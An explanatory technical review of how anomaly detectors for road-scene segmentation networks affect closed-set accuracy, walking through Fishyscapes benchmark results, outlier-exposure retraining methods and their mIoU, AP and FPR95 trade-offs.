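# Trade-off between anomaly detection and closed-set segmentation accuracy in road scenes

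## Two tasks and the scores that measure them

Semantic segmentation is the task of assigning a class to every pixel of an image. In automated driving, the classes are common parts of a street scene, such as road, sidewalk, car, person and traffic light. A neural network learns them from photographs that people have labelled by hand, and its list of classes stays fixed after training. Cars also have to react to objects outside this list, such as lost cargo, wild animals and debris on the road. Anomaly detection in road scenes is the task of flagging the pixels of such objects.

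A developer would like one network to both segment known classes and flag unfamiliar objects, but retraining a segmentation network for the second task can lower its accuracy on the first. Whether accuracy drops, and by how much, depends largely on how the developer attaches the detector to the network.

### Why an unknown object gets a familiar label

For each pixel, the last layer of a typical segmentation network produces one real number per class, the logit. A higher logit means more evidence for that class. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities:

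p(class c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Suppose a network has only three classes and a pixel gets the logits 4 for person, 2 for car and 1 for vegetation. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, and the network labels the pixel person, the class with the highest probability.

The sum in the denominator covers only the known classes, those on the network's list, so their probabilities always add up to 100%, with nothing left for "none of these". Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 5 from each of the three numbers above, which gives −1, −3 and −4, does not change the probabilities. A pixel with weak evidence for every class can therefore get an 84% probability of "person" because the evidence for the other classes is weaker still.

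Closed-set segmentation assigns every pixel one of a predefined set of classes. In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019), a strong segmentation network of the time labelled a tiger in a street scene "person" with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) traces such errors to the closed-set assumption, under which training covers only the predefined classes and provides no explicit mechanism for anything else.

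From here on, "anomaly" means an object that belongs to none of the known classes. Many papers use the word interchangeably with "out-of-distribution" (OoD), but Shoeb and colleagues call objects of an unknown category OoD and reserve "anomaly" for odd members of a known class, such as a strange-looking vehicle.

### Cityscapes and the void label

The known classes usually come from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from 50 cities, mostly in Germany. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, describe 5,000 finely annotated images, each of which took more than an hour and a half to label and check. They split these by city into 2,975 training, 500 validation and 1,525 test images. The test labels are secret, so researchers mostly report accuracy on the validation images.

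Cityscapes annotators used 30 labels, and the benchmark scores 19 of them. Cordts and colleagues dropped the labels that were too rare, and the Cityscapes *dataset overview* lists caravan, trailer, guard rail, bridge and tunnel among the labels treated as void in evaluation. Void is the label for pixels that fit none of the evaluated classes. One part of it, "dynamic", covers movable things such as bins, luggage, chairs and animals, which an anomaly detector should flag. Void also covers mountains, street lights, the backs of traffic signs and regions that annotators could not identify.

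Training and scoring both skip void pixels. A network can call a dog in a Cityscapes image a person, a car or a piece of road without changing its official accuracy. Closed-set accuracy therefore doesn't measure how well a network handles anomalies, and a second measurement is needed. Void pixels also provide ready examples of "none of these", and Blum and colleagues trained three of their detectors on them.

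### Intersection over union

The standard closed-set score starts from a count for each class. True positives (TP) are pixels of the class that the network labels correctly. False positives (FP) are pixels of other classes that wrongly receive the label, and false negatives (FN) are pixels of the class that receive some other label. Intersection over union is

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

with the counts taken over the whole test set instead of image by image. The mean over the known classes is mIoU. Papers quote it in percent, and a fall from 80% to 79% is a loss of one point.

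Suppose a toy test set has 10,000 pixels, of which 9,000 are road, 900 are car and 100 are fence. A perfect network scores 100% on every metric. In each of the three cases below, the network gets 50 pixels wrong in a different way.

| 50 wrong pixels | Road IoU | Car IoU | Fence IoU | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence labelled as road | 99.4 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 83.1 |
| Road labelled as fence | 99.4 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 88.7 |
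| Road labelled as car | 99.4 | 94.7 | 100.0 | 98.1 |

In all three rows 99.5% of the pixels are correct, yet the loss in mIoU ranges from 2 points to 17. The loss depends on whether the errors involve a small class, even one that only gains pixels. In the second row every fence pixel is still correct, but the IoU for fence drops by a third because some road pixels are mislabelled as fence.

The real dataset has the same imbalance. *Adding Seemingly Uninformative Labels Helps in Low Data Regimes* (2020), a study of training with few images, reports that road covers about a third of all Cityscapes pixels and fence under 1%. *AUCSeg* (2024), which deals with rare classes in segmentation, separately counts fence at 0.85% of the training pixels and finds one class in only 142 of the 2,975 training images. On the validation set, *SPCL* (2021) lists 11 of the 19 classes below 1%, including fence,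 wall, rider, truck, bus and train. Classes that each cover less than 1% of the pixels therefore carry more than half of the weight in mIoU.

Each class contributes one nineteenth of the score, so a fall of 19 points in fence IoU lowers mIoU by one point. If a network that labelled fences perfectly began to miss 19% of fence pixels, the errors would cover about 0.16% of the image area, or one pixel in 600. Mislabelling the same number of road pixels as building would lower mIoU by less than a tenth of a point. So a drop of one or two points after retraining may come from a slight general decline or from a large decline in a couple of rare classes, and it is impossible to tell which from mIoU alone.

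A control experiment by Cordts and colleagues shows the effect of weighting all classes equally. For every test image, they predicted the most common training label at each position. Road reached an IoU of 80.0%, but thirteen classes, including fence, scored zero, and the mean was 10.1%. The best trained network in their 2016 comparison reached 97.6% on road, 47.6% on fence and a mean of 67.1%. In 2025, Shoeb and colleagues used a network with a mean IoU of 83%.

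mIoU weights all classes equally, but within a class, objects that cover more pixels count for more. In the class "person", one pedestrian close to the camera can outweigh a dozen distant ones. Cordts and colleagues offer a second, instance-weighted score to correct for this, but Fishyscapes reports plain mIoU.

### Ranking pixels by an anomaly score

An anomaly detector assigns each pixel an anomaly score, which should be higher on anomalies than on known classes. The simplest score is 100% minus the highest softmax probability. The detector flags pixels that score above an operating threshold as anomalous. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision.

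Average precision (AP), which some papers call AUPRC, is the area under the precision-recall curve. It summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% recall, measures performance at a single threshold. It is the share of known-class pixels that the detector wrongly flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels. Higher AP and lower FPR95 are better.

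Suppose ten pixels, two of them anomalous, are sorted from the highest score to the lowest, and the anomalous pixels rank first and third. Precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, which averages to an AP of 83%. Catching at least 95% of two pixels means catching both, so the threshold must include the top three pixels. One of the eight known pixels is then flagged too, giving an FPR95 of 12.5%. If the second anomalous pixel ranked last instead of third, AP would fall to 60%, which might still look respectable, but FPR95 would rise to 100% because every known pixel would rank above it.

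This also happens with real data. In the comparison by Shoeb and colleagues on LostAndFound-NoKnown, a set of photographs with real obstacles on the road, a method listed as LR has the second-best AP, 83.7%, but an FPR95 of 100%. AP depends heavily on the top of the ranking and FPR95 on the hardest anomalies, so papers tend to report both.

AP became the main score because anomalies occupy so few pixels. The older alternative is the ROC curve, which plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of known pixels wrongly flagged. If 3,000 of a million pixels are anomalous, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the known pixels looks close to perfect on a ROC curve. But it flags 9,970 known pixels and only 2,850 anomalous ones. Its precision is therefore 22%, which lowers AP but isn't visible on the ROC curve.

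The 0.3% in that example is the share of anomalous pixels in the Lost & Found part of Fishyscapes. A random score would also have an AP of 0.3% there, because flagging pixels at random gives a precision equal to the share that are anomalous. In the benchmark's synthetic Static part, that share is 2.5%. An AP of 10% is therefore over thirty times chance on Lost & Found but four times chance on Static, so AP values from different datasets can't be compared directly.

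*Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) describes several sources of test anomalies: real objects placed on roads, odd photographs collected from the web, cut-outs pasted into ordinary street scenes, relabelled void regions, and known classes withheld from training. Some datasets, such as the simulated StreetHazards, also label the known classes. Others, such as the two photograph sets of the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark, only label which pixels are anomalous. According to Shoeb and colleagues, it has become common practice to measure detection on an external dataset and closed-set accuracy on the original one, so a network's AP and mIoU come from different images.

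### Three ways to add a detector

One design retrains the segmentation network itself. Blum and colleagues, for instance, trained a network with void as a twentieth class, so that the void output could serve as the anomaly score. This training changes weights that also produce the logits for the original classes, such as road and fence, so the network's predictions for those classes may change too.

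Retraining often uses outlier exposure, in which images or pasted objects from outside the known classes stand in for anomalies. Shoeb and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to paste objects from COCO or ADE20K, two general-purpose image collections, into street scenes or show them as whole images, and then fine-tune the network. The loss function may reward spread-out probabilities on the foreign pixels, lower all their logits or assign them a class of their own. Ideally, a network trained on pasted giraffes and sofas will also flag a fallen ladder, but it may instead learn to recognise the particular stand-ins or the pasting. Shoeb and colleagues therefore left Fishyscapes Static out of their comparison, because its pasted anomalies resemble those used in training.

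A design that takes less compute applies a formula to the outputs of the trained network. One such score is the highest softmax probability. Another is the softmax entropy, −Σ p log p, which is largest when the probability is spread evenly over the classes. Both fail on the tiger, which the network misclassifies with high confidence. The highest raw logit keeps the overall level of evidence, which softmax discards, and this sometimes helps. Shoeb and colleagues tested these scores on a network with a modern image encoder. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, the softmax entropy reached an AP of 36.9% and the highest logit 60.2%, though on a second obstacle dataset the two tied at 42.7%. People retrain networks because of gains like those from training with COCO outliers, which lifted AP to 85.4% and 81.5% respectively.

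Another approach is to train a separate module, with its own weights, on top of the finished segmentation network without changing the network's weights. Blum and colleagues trained a normalizing flow, a model that estimates how probable a given vector is, on the feature vectors that ordinary training images produce inside a segmentation network. A pixel whose features are improbable gets a high anomaly score.

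Post-hoc detectors, whether formulas or separate modules, do not change closed-set mIoU because they leave the segmentation network's weights, and therefore its logits and labels, unchanged. This holds only until a system uses a thresholded anomaly score to override the labels. False alarms then remove correctly labelled road and fence pixels. A later measure, open-IoU, counts this loss, which ordinary mIoU leaves out.

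Outlier exposure and retraining are separate choices, although papers often combine them. Bayesian DeepLab, one of the Fishyscapes detectors, needs a retrained network but no outlier images. It adds layers that randomly switch off parts of the network and measures how much repeated predictions disagree. Conversely, one variant of the flow detector uses a few anomalous examples to weight its scores without changing the segmentation network. If accuracy falls after retraining with outliers, the cause may be the outliers, the retraining, or both.

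Blum and colleagues wrote that outlier detection "should not come at high cost of performance", so they reported Cityscapes mIoU alongside AP and FPR95. Reporting these scores together lets readers check whether better detection reduces accuracy on the known classes, and in which designs. This effect has to be measured for retrained networks. It is already known for post-hoc detectors, where the open question is whether they can match the detection performance gained by retraining.

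## The Fishyscapes results of 2019 to 2021

A group at ETH Zürich launched Fishyscapes in 2019 as the first public benchmark for anomaly detection in segmented street scenes. Its results table provides early evidence on whether better detection lowers segmentation accuracy.

### Pasted objects, real obstacles and hidden tests

Blum and colleagues built the synthetic part, Static, from Cityscapes validation images. They cut animals, furniture, boats and other objects out of Pascal VOC, a general-purpose image collection, and pasted them in at random sizes and positions, with cows more likely in the lower half of the image and birds in the upper half. They adjusted the objects' colour and brightness to match the surroundings, and added artificial fog to some backgrounds so that nobody could find the objects by comparing an image with the original photograph. The test set has 1,000 images.

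The real part reuses Lost & Found, an older collection of obstacle photographs taken with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. Its original labels cover only the obstacles and a coarse outline of the road. The Fishyscapes team relabelled each pixel as obstacle, known background or void, and dropped scenes where the obstacle was a child or a bicycle because Cityscapes has classes for both. That left 100 public validation images and 275 test images from other locations, including small residential streets, industrial areas and parking lots. Most of the obstacles are very small. A third part, Web, changes every few months and contains pasted objects newly collected from the internet.

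Participants submit programs, which the organisers run on secret test images. If both the street scenes and the anomalies were public, a developer could train a classifier to separate the two, and its score would look just like that of a detector that recognises anything unfamiliar.

The organisers' own detectors all build on DeepLabv3+, a leading segmentation network of the time. The benchmark ranks methods by AP alone but also reports FPR95 and mIoU, so a method could lose ten points of mIoU and still come first. Another column marks the methods that require retraining. Blum and colleagues warned that special losses can impair segmentation, and they listed avoiding retraining as one advantage of learned embedding density, the detector they proposed in the same paper.

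Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, in *Fishyscapes*, a workshop paper of the same year, published these results (all in percent):

| Detector | Retrained | mIoU | Lost & Found AP | Lost & Found FPR95 | Static AP | Static FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random score | no | 80.3 | 0.3 | 95.0 | 2.5 | 95.0 |
| Highest softmax probability | no | 80.3 | 1.8 | 44.8 | 12.9 | 39.8 |
| Softmax entropy | no | 80.3 | 2.9 | 44.8 | 15.4 | 39.8 |
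| Nearest-neighbour density | no | 80.3 | 3.5 | 30.0 | 44.0 | 20.2 |
| Learned embedding density, logistic regression | no | 80.3 | 4.7 | 24.4 | 57.2 | 13.4 |
| Learned embedding density, minimum | no | 80.3 | 4.3 | 47.2 | 62.1 | 17.4 |
| Entropy maximisation on void | yes | 79.0 | 1.7 | 30.6 | 27.5 | 23.6 |
| Bayesian DeepLab | yes | 73.8 | 9.8 | 38.5 | 48.7 | 15.5 |
| Dirichlet DeepLab | yes | 70.5 | 34.3 | 47.4 | 31.3 | 84.6 |
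| Void as an extra class | yes | 70.4 | 10.3 | 22.1 | 45.0 | 19.4 |

### The four retrained networks

Entropy maximisation trains the network to predict the correct label on known classes, as usual, and to spread its probability evenly over the 19 classes on void pixels. The softmax entropy then serves as the anomaly score. Blum and colleagues used void pixels as stand-ins for anomalies because the objects in Static come from Pascal VOC, and training on Pascal VOC would have shown the network the kinds of objects it would be tested on. The retrained network lost 1.3 points of mIoU.

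Its detection results can be compared with those of plain softmax entropy in the table, which applies the same formula to the original network. Retraining raised AP on Static from 15.4% to 27.5% and lowered FPR95 on both datasets, but AP on Lost & Found fell from 2.9% to 1.7%. On that dataset, the hardest obstacles ranked higher after retraining, but there were even more false alarms at the top of the ranking.

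The void classifier, which has void as a twentieth class, detects anomalies better than entropy maximisation on both datasets and has the lowest FPR95 on Lost & Found, but its mIoU is 9.9 points below the baseline.

Part of this loss may come from how the mIoU is computed. When the twentieth output is highest on a road pixel, the network labels the pixel void, which is a false negative for road under the usual definition of IoU. If the mIoU were instead computed by ignoring the void output and taking the highest of the other 19 classes, the pixel might still count as road. Blum and colleagues do not say which rule they used, in the paper or its appendix. The only clue is a side experiment in which they tested how well each score predicts the network's own labelling errors. They dismissed the void classifier's result as meaningless because a high void output "produces the exact misclassification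 it is detecting". That experiment therefore counted a known pixel labelled void as an error, and the Cityscapes mIoU probably follows the same rule.

If it does, false alarms lower the void classifier's mIoU but not that of the other methods, whose anomaly scores never override a label. The effect could be large. If the void output took 12% of the correctly labelled pixels from every class, mIoU would fall from 80.3% to 70.4% without any new confusion between known classes. Training with an extra class can also make the network worse at segmenting the known classes, and the published figures do not separate the two effects.

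Bayesian DeepLab, which Mukhoti and Gal introduced in 2018, runs each image several times through its random layers and uses the mutual information as a measure of disagreement:

mutual information = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the single predictions

If there are two classes, and one pass over a pixel gives 90% to person while another gives 90% to car, the average is 50–50. Its entropy is 1 bit and that of each pass is only 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If both passes give 50–50, the average and each pass have an entropy of 1 bit, and the mutual information is zero. The score is therefore high where the passes disagree and low where they are equally undecided, as may happen on the border between two objects. On the pasted objects, mutual information reached an AP of 48.7%, against 38.7% for the entropy of the averaged prediction.

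Bayesian DeepLab's mIoU is 6.5 points below the baseline's, but the random layers are not the only difference between the two networks. The baseline uses the Xception-71 encoder and the published weights of the original DeepLab model. For Bayesian DeepLab, Blum and colleagues followed Mukhoti and Gal in using the shallower Xception-65, and they trained the network themselves for 90,000 steps. Isolating the random layers' effect on mIoU would require an Xception-65 network trained the same way without them, which the table doesn't include.

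Dirichlet DeepLab adapts a method that Malinin and Gales published in 2018. For each pixel, it outputs a Dirichlet distribution over all possible sets of class probabilities, whereas an ordinary network outputs a single set. The distribution's shape depends on one positive number α per class, computed as the exponential of that class's logit. When the α values are large, the distribution concentrates around a single set of probabilities, and when every α equals 1, all sets are equally likely. The training loss adds two terms to the ordinary classification loss, one that favors a sharp distribution on known pixels and one that favors a flat distribution on void pixels. The anomaly score measures how spread out the distribution is.

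With this training, the classifier converged only after Blum and colleagues cut the weight of the two Dirichlet terms to a tenth and started every layer except the last from the original DeepLab weights. It did not converge at all with an alternative form of the first term. The network lost 9.8 points of mIoU and detected anomalies erratically. Its AP on Lost & Found is by far the best in the table, but its FPR95 there is slightly worse than that of plain softmax. On Static, its FPR95 of 84.6% is not far from that of a random score.

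Blum and colleagues attributed this network's poor results on the pasted objects to unstable optimisation. But in the workshop paper, which added Lost & Found, they saw a clear advantage in the network because it distinguished anomalies from streets that merely looked different from Cityscapes.

### Detectors on the unchanged network

Nearest-neighbour density compares the features of a test image with features stored from training images. A pixel gets a high anomaly score if even its 20 nearest neighbours are dissimilar. Each image requires more than 10,000 nearest-neighbour searches per layer, so Fishyscapes used a single layer and stored features from only 1,000 of the 2,975 training images.

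Learned embedding density replaces the stored features with a normalizing flow. The flow is an invertible function that maps a feature vector z to a vector η of the same length, and training makes η follow a standard normal distribution as closely as possible. The probability of the original features follows from

log p(z) = log p(η) + log |det(dη/dz)|

where the determinant corrects for how much the flow stretches or compresses the space around z. The anomaly score is −log p(z). Blum and colleagues trained separate flows for several layers and combined them in two ways. The "minimum" variant flags a pixel only if its features are improbable in every layer. The other variant weights the layers by logistic regression, for which it needs some validation images with anomalies.

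On Static, the minimum variant has the highest AP in the table, ahead of every retrained network. On Lost & Found, no detector on the unchanged network exceeds 4.7% AP, which is about 16 times chance, but most of the pixels these detectors flag are false alarms. The team had chosen the network layers for both density methods using the Lost & Found validation images, so a lack of tuning on real images does not explain the gap.

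Static may instead have overstated the performance of these methods. On the Web images, AP for the minimum variant fell from 78.9% in March 2019 to 41.9% in June, after the organisers improved how they blended pasted objects into the scene. They later concluded that the density methods had been detecting traces of the blending. On the June images, the void classifier and Bayesian DeepLab had the highest AP, at 56.8% and 54.7%.

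The density methods look better by FPR95. The logistic-regression variant reaches 24.4% on Lost & Found, against 22.1% for the void classifier, which lost almost ten points of mIoU. Neither would be usable in a car, since catching 95% of the obstacle pixels would mean flagging more than a fifth of all other pixels.

### Whether the table shows a trade-off

Blum and colleagues read the table as evidence of a trade-off. In their view, Bayesian DeepLab and the void classifier are consistently among the best detectors but need special training losses that lower mIoU by up to 10 points. Embedding methods avoid this drop in mIoU, but their detection performance varies greatly between datasets.

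The results give some evidence of a trade-off. All four retrained networks segment less accurately than the baseline, and the three highest APs on Lost & Found come from networks that lost at least 6.5 points. On the June Web images, every retrained network has a higher AP than any detector on the unchanged network.

But methods that lost more segmentation accuracy did not reliably detect anomalies better. The void classifier and Dirichlet DeepLab have practically the same mIoU, yet Dirichlet DeepLab has more than three times the void classifier's AP on Lost & Found, while the void classifier's AP is 14 points higher on Static. Entropy maximisation lost some segmentation accuracy and also got a lower AP on real obstacles. The best detector on Static lost no segmentation accuracy.

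In the strict sense, a trade-off means that a method can detect more anomalies only by segmenting less accurately. To test this, one would train the same network several times with different weights on the anomaly loss and plot AP against mIoU. The Fishyscapes table has only one point per method and no error ranges. It also doesn't include a DeepLabv3+ network that the same team retrained without any special loss, which would serve as a control. Differences in training procedure alone could plausibly explain a drop in mIoU as small as the 1.3 points for entropy maximisation.

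Evidence also suggests that the Cityscapes column understates the loss of segmentation accuracy. Blum and colleagues also reported mIoU on 185 difficult images that they had assembled for the experiment on labelling errors. These images contain the usual known classes and show foggy streets from two datasets, dashcam scenes from WildDash, and 50 scenes from Mapillary Vistas, a street dataset with more varied locations.

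| Network | mIoU on Cityscapes | mIoU on difficult images | Loss on Cityscapes | Loss on difficult images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DeepLabv3+ | 80.3 | 45.5 | – | – |
| Entropy maximisation on void | 79.0 | 35.8 | 1.3 | 9.7 |
| Bayesian DeepLab | 73.8 | 30.3 | 6.5 | 15.2 |
| Dirichlet DeepLab | 70.5 | 37.5 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Void as an extra class | 70.4 | 32.3 | 9.9 | 13.2 |

Entropy maximisation barely lowers mIoU on Cityscapes but lowers it by nearly ten points here. Dirichlet DeepLab, which has one of the two largest losses on Cityscapes, has the highest mIoU of the retrained networks here. With only 185 images, the IoU of a rare class may depend on a handful of objects, and the comparison lacks the same controls as before. Even so, a developer who looked only at the Cityscapes column could badly misjudge how retraining affects a network in fog.

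### New entries and new conclusions by 2021

In 2019, Blum and colleagues concluded that training on outlier data gave no better results than training without it, at least when the training outliers were very different from the test anomalies. In the workshop version, they rated the two approaches as on par for most datasets. At that point, all the networks in the table that had trained on outliers had used Cityscapes void pixels.

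The benchmark opened to outside submissions in August 2019, and one of the first was the outlier head from *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift* (Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues, 2019). The network has two sets of outputs on top of shared layers. One assigns each pixel to a known class, and the other, the outlier head, estimates the probability that the pixel is an outlier. The training outliers come from ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection. Bevandić and colleagues showed the network some whole ImageNet pictures and pasted others into street scenes. They didn't use void pixels as outliers because many of these look like known classes.

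The classification loss skips outlier pixels, so the outputs for classes such as road and fence are never trained on them directly. This was meant to preserve segmentation accuracy, but the outlier head's loss still changes the layers that the head shares with the class outputs.

The model in *Dense open-set recognition based on training with noisy negative images* (Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues, 2021) has two versions on the leaderboard, with Cityscapes mIoUs of 77.7% and 77.3%. In the second version, the pasted patches vary in size from 0.1% to 10% of the image, which helps with small obstacles. Its AP was 86.2% on Static and 21.2% on Lost & Found. Max-softmax detects the edges of objects well, and therefore small objects, whereas the outlier head is better at detecting large ones. The paper combines the two by multiplying the outlier probability by one minus the highest softmax probability.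 This raised AP on Lost & Found to 30.9% and lowered FPR95 from 36.9% to 22.2%, but slightly lowered AP on Static.

By December 2020, the best detector on every Fishyscapes dataset used outlier data in training. The margin was narrowest on Static, where the outlier head scored 86.2% and learned embedding density scored 62.1%. It was wider on Lost & Found, at 43.2% to 9.8%. The organisers therefore reversed their view in 2021 and concluded that methods supervised with outliers consistently outperformed those without such supervision.

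The outlier head trains on pasted patches, and Static consists of them, so it could have learned simply to spot pasting. To guard against this in Web, from January 2020 the organisers also pasted in ordinary Cityscapes objects, such as cars and people, which a detector must not flag. In the October 2020 edition the outlier head still had the highest AP, 64.0%, compared with 35.8% for Bayesian DeepLab, the best method without outlier data.

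The organisers again described a trade-off, with accuracy losses of up to 10%, but now gave the outlier head instead of the void classifier as an example. The examples fit this claim poorly. The outlier head was only three points below the DeepLabv3+ baseline, and Bayesian DeepLab, with an AP of 9.8% on Lost & Found, was far behind the best detector there, as in 2019.

Di Biase, Blum and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*, drew a different conclusion from much the same leaderboard. They grant that the earlier entries suggest a trade-off, but argue that their own detector, SynBoost, invalidates the hypothesis because it set the record of 43.2% on Lost & Found without changing the segmentation network. This refutes the claim that good detection must reduce segmentation accuracy, but leaves open whether retraining the network reduces it. SynBoost's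 mIoU of 83.5% comes from a stronger segmentation network than DeepLabv3+, so it is not evidence that the detector helps segmentation.

Di Biase and colleagues say the outlier head compromises segmentation accuracy, but the leaderboard alone is not enough to show this. The outlier head's network uses a different encoder, DenseNet-169, and was trained on images from Vistas and WildDash as well as Cityscapes, so the three-point gap to DeepLabv3+ may have nothing to do with outliers.

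### A matched baseline for the outlier head

Bevandić and colleagues report no Cityscapes score for their network without the outlier head, but they made the comparison on other datasets. In 2019 they trained the same DenseNet-169 network on Vistas in five ways and measured mIoU on WildDash, whose images are harder than the training images. To test anomaly detection, they pasted animals into the WildDash scenes.

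| Training | mIoU on WildDash | AP on pasted animals |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers, highest softmax probability as score | 49.1 | 6.0 |
| Outlier head | 47.4 | 46.8 |
| Even probabilities on outliers | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| Outliers as an extra class | 45.6 | 33.6 |
| Separate yes/no output for each class | 42.7 | 57.3 |

Bevandić and colleagues found that every method they tested for training with outliers lowered accuracy, by 1.7 to 6.4 points. As on Fishyscapes, adding an extra class lowered accuracy more than training for even probabilities did, but the difference was 1.1 points instead of 8.6. They measured mIoU separately from outlier detection, which may have kept false alarms out of the score. They also used different outliers, so the comparison doesn't show how Fishyscapes counted void predictions.

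When Bevandić and colleagues repeated the experiment for the 2021 paper with a revised training procedure, the outlier head lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on WildDash. It made almost no difference on the Vistas validation images, where mIoU was 76.4% for a network trained without outliers and 76.5% and 76.3% for the two networks with an outlier head. AP on the Lost & Found validation images rose from 7.8% without outliers to 36.9% with patches of varied size. On StreetHazards, a simulated dataset, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 66.3% and 66.9% with an outlier head.

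These are the closest comparisons available for any retrained method on the early leaderboard, and they suggest that most of the outlier head's three-point deficit on Cityscapes comes from the underlying network. The method still lost accuracy on WildDash, as entropy maximisation did on the difficult Fishyscapes images, and in both cases accuracy on the usual validation images changed little. The WildDash and Vistas experiments also differ in training, since the networks in the Vistas comparison were trained on images at varying scales and with the WildDash validation images.

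In the 2019 paper, Bevandić and colleagues also tested the outlier head with six encoders and found another hint of a tension between the two tasks, as encoders with better segmentation tended to detect pasted animals less well. ResNet-50 had the lowest mIoU on WildDash (41.7%) and the highest AP (56.2%), while DenseNet-201 had the highest mIoU (47.6%) and the lowest AP (36.9%). However, the AP values are noisy. DenseNet-169 had an AP of 46.8% in the 2019 paper and 34.9% (standard deviation 6.8 points) in the 2021 paper, so a change of training procedure moved AP by more than half the gap between the best and worst encoders.

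## Retraining with outlier images: entropy maximisation and PEBAL

Fine-tuning continues training a finished segmentation network for a few epochs (passes through the training images). The baseline is the same network before fine-tuning, so a drop in mIoU cannot be due to a different encoder, as it might be for several Fishyscapes entries. Entropy maximisation, often called Meta-OoD, and PEBAL both fine-tune with COCO images as outliers, and both became standard comparisons in later papers.

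### A loss with two parts

Entropy maximisation did poorly in Fishyscapes, where Blum and colleagues trained it on void pixels. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, kept the method but took the outliers from COCO. Their training loss is

L = (1 − λ) · L_known + λ · L_outlier

L_known is the usual segmentation loss, the average of −log p(correct class) over pixels of known classes. L_outlier is the average over outlier pixels of

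−(1/q) Σ_c log p(class c)

where q is the number of known classes, 19 for Cityscapes. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the outliers count.

The outlier loss is lowest when every class has the same probability, 1/q, which also maximises the softmax entropy. In the earlier three-class example, with probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, the outlier loss is 1.84. Equal probabilities would reduce it to its minimum of log 3, or 1.10. The loss grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, so it is largest when the network assigns nearly all the probability for a box on the road to "road" and almost none to the other 18 classes.

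This training adds no output to the network, so false alarms cannot lower mIoU until someone applies a threshold to the entropy.

Chan and colleagues discarded all COCO images that contain Cityscapes classes, such as people or cars, and all images less than 480 pixels high or wide, which left 46,751. In each epoch they mixed 297 of these, drawn at random, into the 2,975 Cityscapes training images. They fine-tuned a DeepLabv3+ network for four epochs, using at most 1,188 different COCO images. They set λ to 0.9, which gives the outlier term nine times the weight of the segmentation term, but the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the network's parameters, was only 0.00001.

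They had first tried retraining on void pixels. After eight epochs with λ = 0.05, the network was better at finding void objects in Cityscapes, but its AP on Lost & Found fell from 46% to 17% because the entropy also rose on many known pixels. Training on void pixels also lowered AP on real obstacles in Fishyscapes. Void pixels are probably too specific to Cityscapes to stand in for other objects.

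COCO images vary in usefulness too. In *Neural Network Meta Classifier*, Runtas and Petković (2024) repeated the fine-tuning many times with different subsets and reported the best run for each. With the full COCO selection, AP on Lost & Found rose from 46% to 75%. It reached 78% with only images where outliers cover at most a fifth of the pixels, but only 48% with images where they cover at least four fifths. They suspect that the network learns most from objects with clear outlines and space between them. They did not report mIoU, so the effect of the image choice on segmentation is unknown. A poor choice could reduce accuracy on the known classes while barely improving anomaly detection.

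### Results for two networks

Chan and colleagues also fine-tuned DualGCN, a lighter and less accurate segmentation network. They published these results, here in percent:

| Network | Fine-tuned | mIoU | Lost & Found AP | Lost & Found FPR95 | Static AP | Static FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | no | 90 | 46 | 35 | 28 | 18 |
| DeepLabv3+ | yes | 89 | 76 | 9 | 81 | 5 |
| DualGCN | no | 80 | 36 | 30 | 7 | 46 |
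| DualGCN | yes | 76 | 51 | 12 | 38 | 21 |

The anomaly score is the softmax entropy in every row. mIoU comes from the Cityscapes validation images, and the Static scores come from the 30 public validation images of Fishyscapes Static.

The Lost & Found scores aren't comparable with those on the Fishyscapes leaderboard, where plain entropy had an AP of 2.9%. Chan and colleagues used the 1,203 test images of the original dataset with its coarser labels, so false alarms on buildings or trees don't affect the scores, and children on the road count as anomalies.

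Detection improved because entropy, which measures the network's uncertainty, rose mainly on obstacle pixels. In DeepLabv3+, the median entropy of these pixels rose from 0.29 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, while that of road pixels fell from 0.02 to 0.01.

The "meta" in Meta-OoD refers to a second step, in which a logistic regression discards flagged regions that are likely false alarms. This step does not change the network's weights, so any change in mIoU before thresholding comes from the fine-tuning.

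The drop in mIoU from 90% to 89% is rounded and comes from one run. Chan and colleagues also repeated the DeepLabv3+ experiment eight times, each with different random COCO images and ten epochs of training. On average, mIoU fell from 90.30% to 88.95% (standard deviation 0.41 points), and AP on Lost & Found was 72.6% (standard deviation 4.3 points). The 76% AP in the table matches the peak AP on the test images during training, so the repeated runs are a safer guide. In those runs, retraining lowered mIoU by about 1.3 points and raised AP by about 27 points.

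### Why the baseline scores 90%

An mIoU of 90% is suspiciously high. The DeepLabv3+ network in Fishyscapes scored 80.3%, and papers that take their network from the same source as Chan and colleagues often quote 83.5%. That source is *Improving Semantic Segmentation via Video Propagation and Label Relaxation*, by Zhu, Sapra and colleagues (2018) at Nvidia. Its network combines DeepLabv3+ with a large encoder, WideResNet38.

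The 83.5% is Zhu and colleagues' score on the Cityscapes test images, obtained by averaging predictions over several image sizes. The 90% is a score on the validation images, which the network had trained on.

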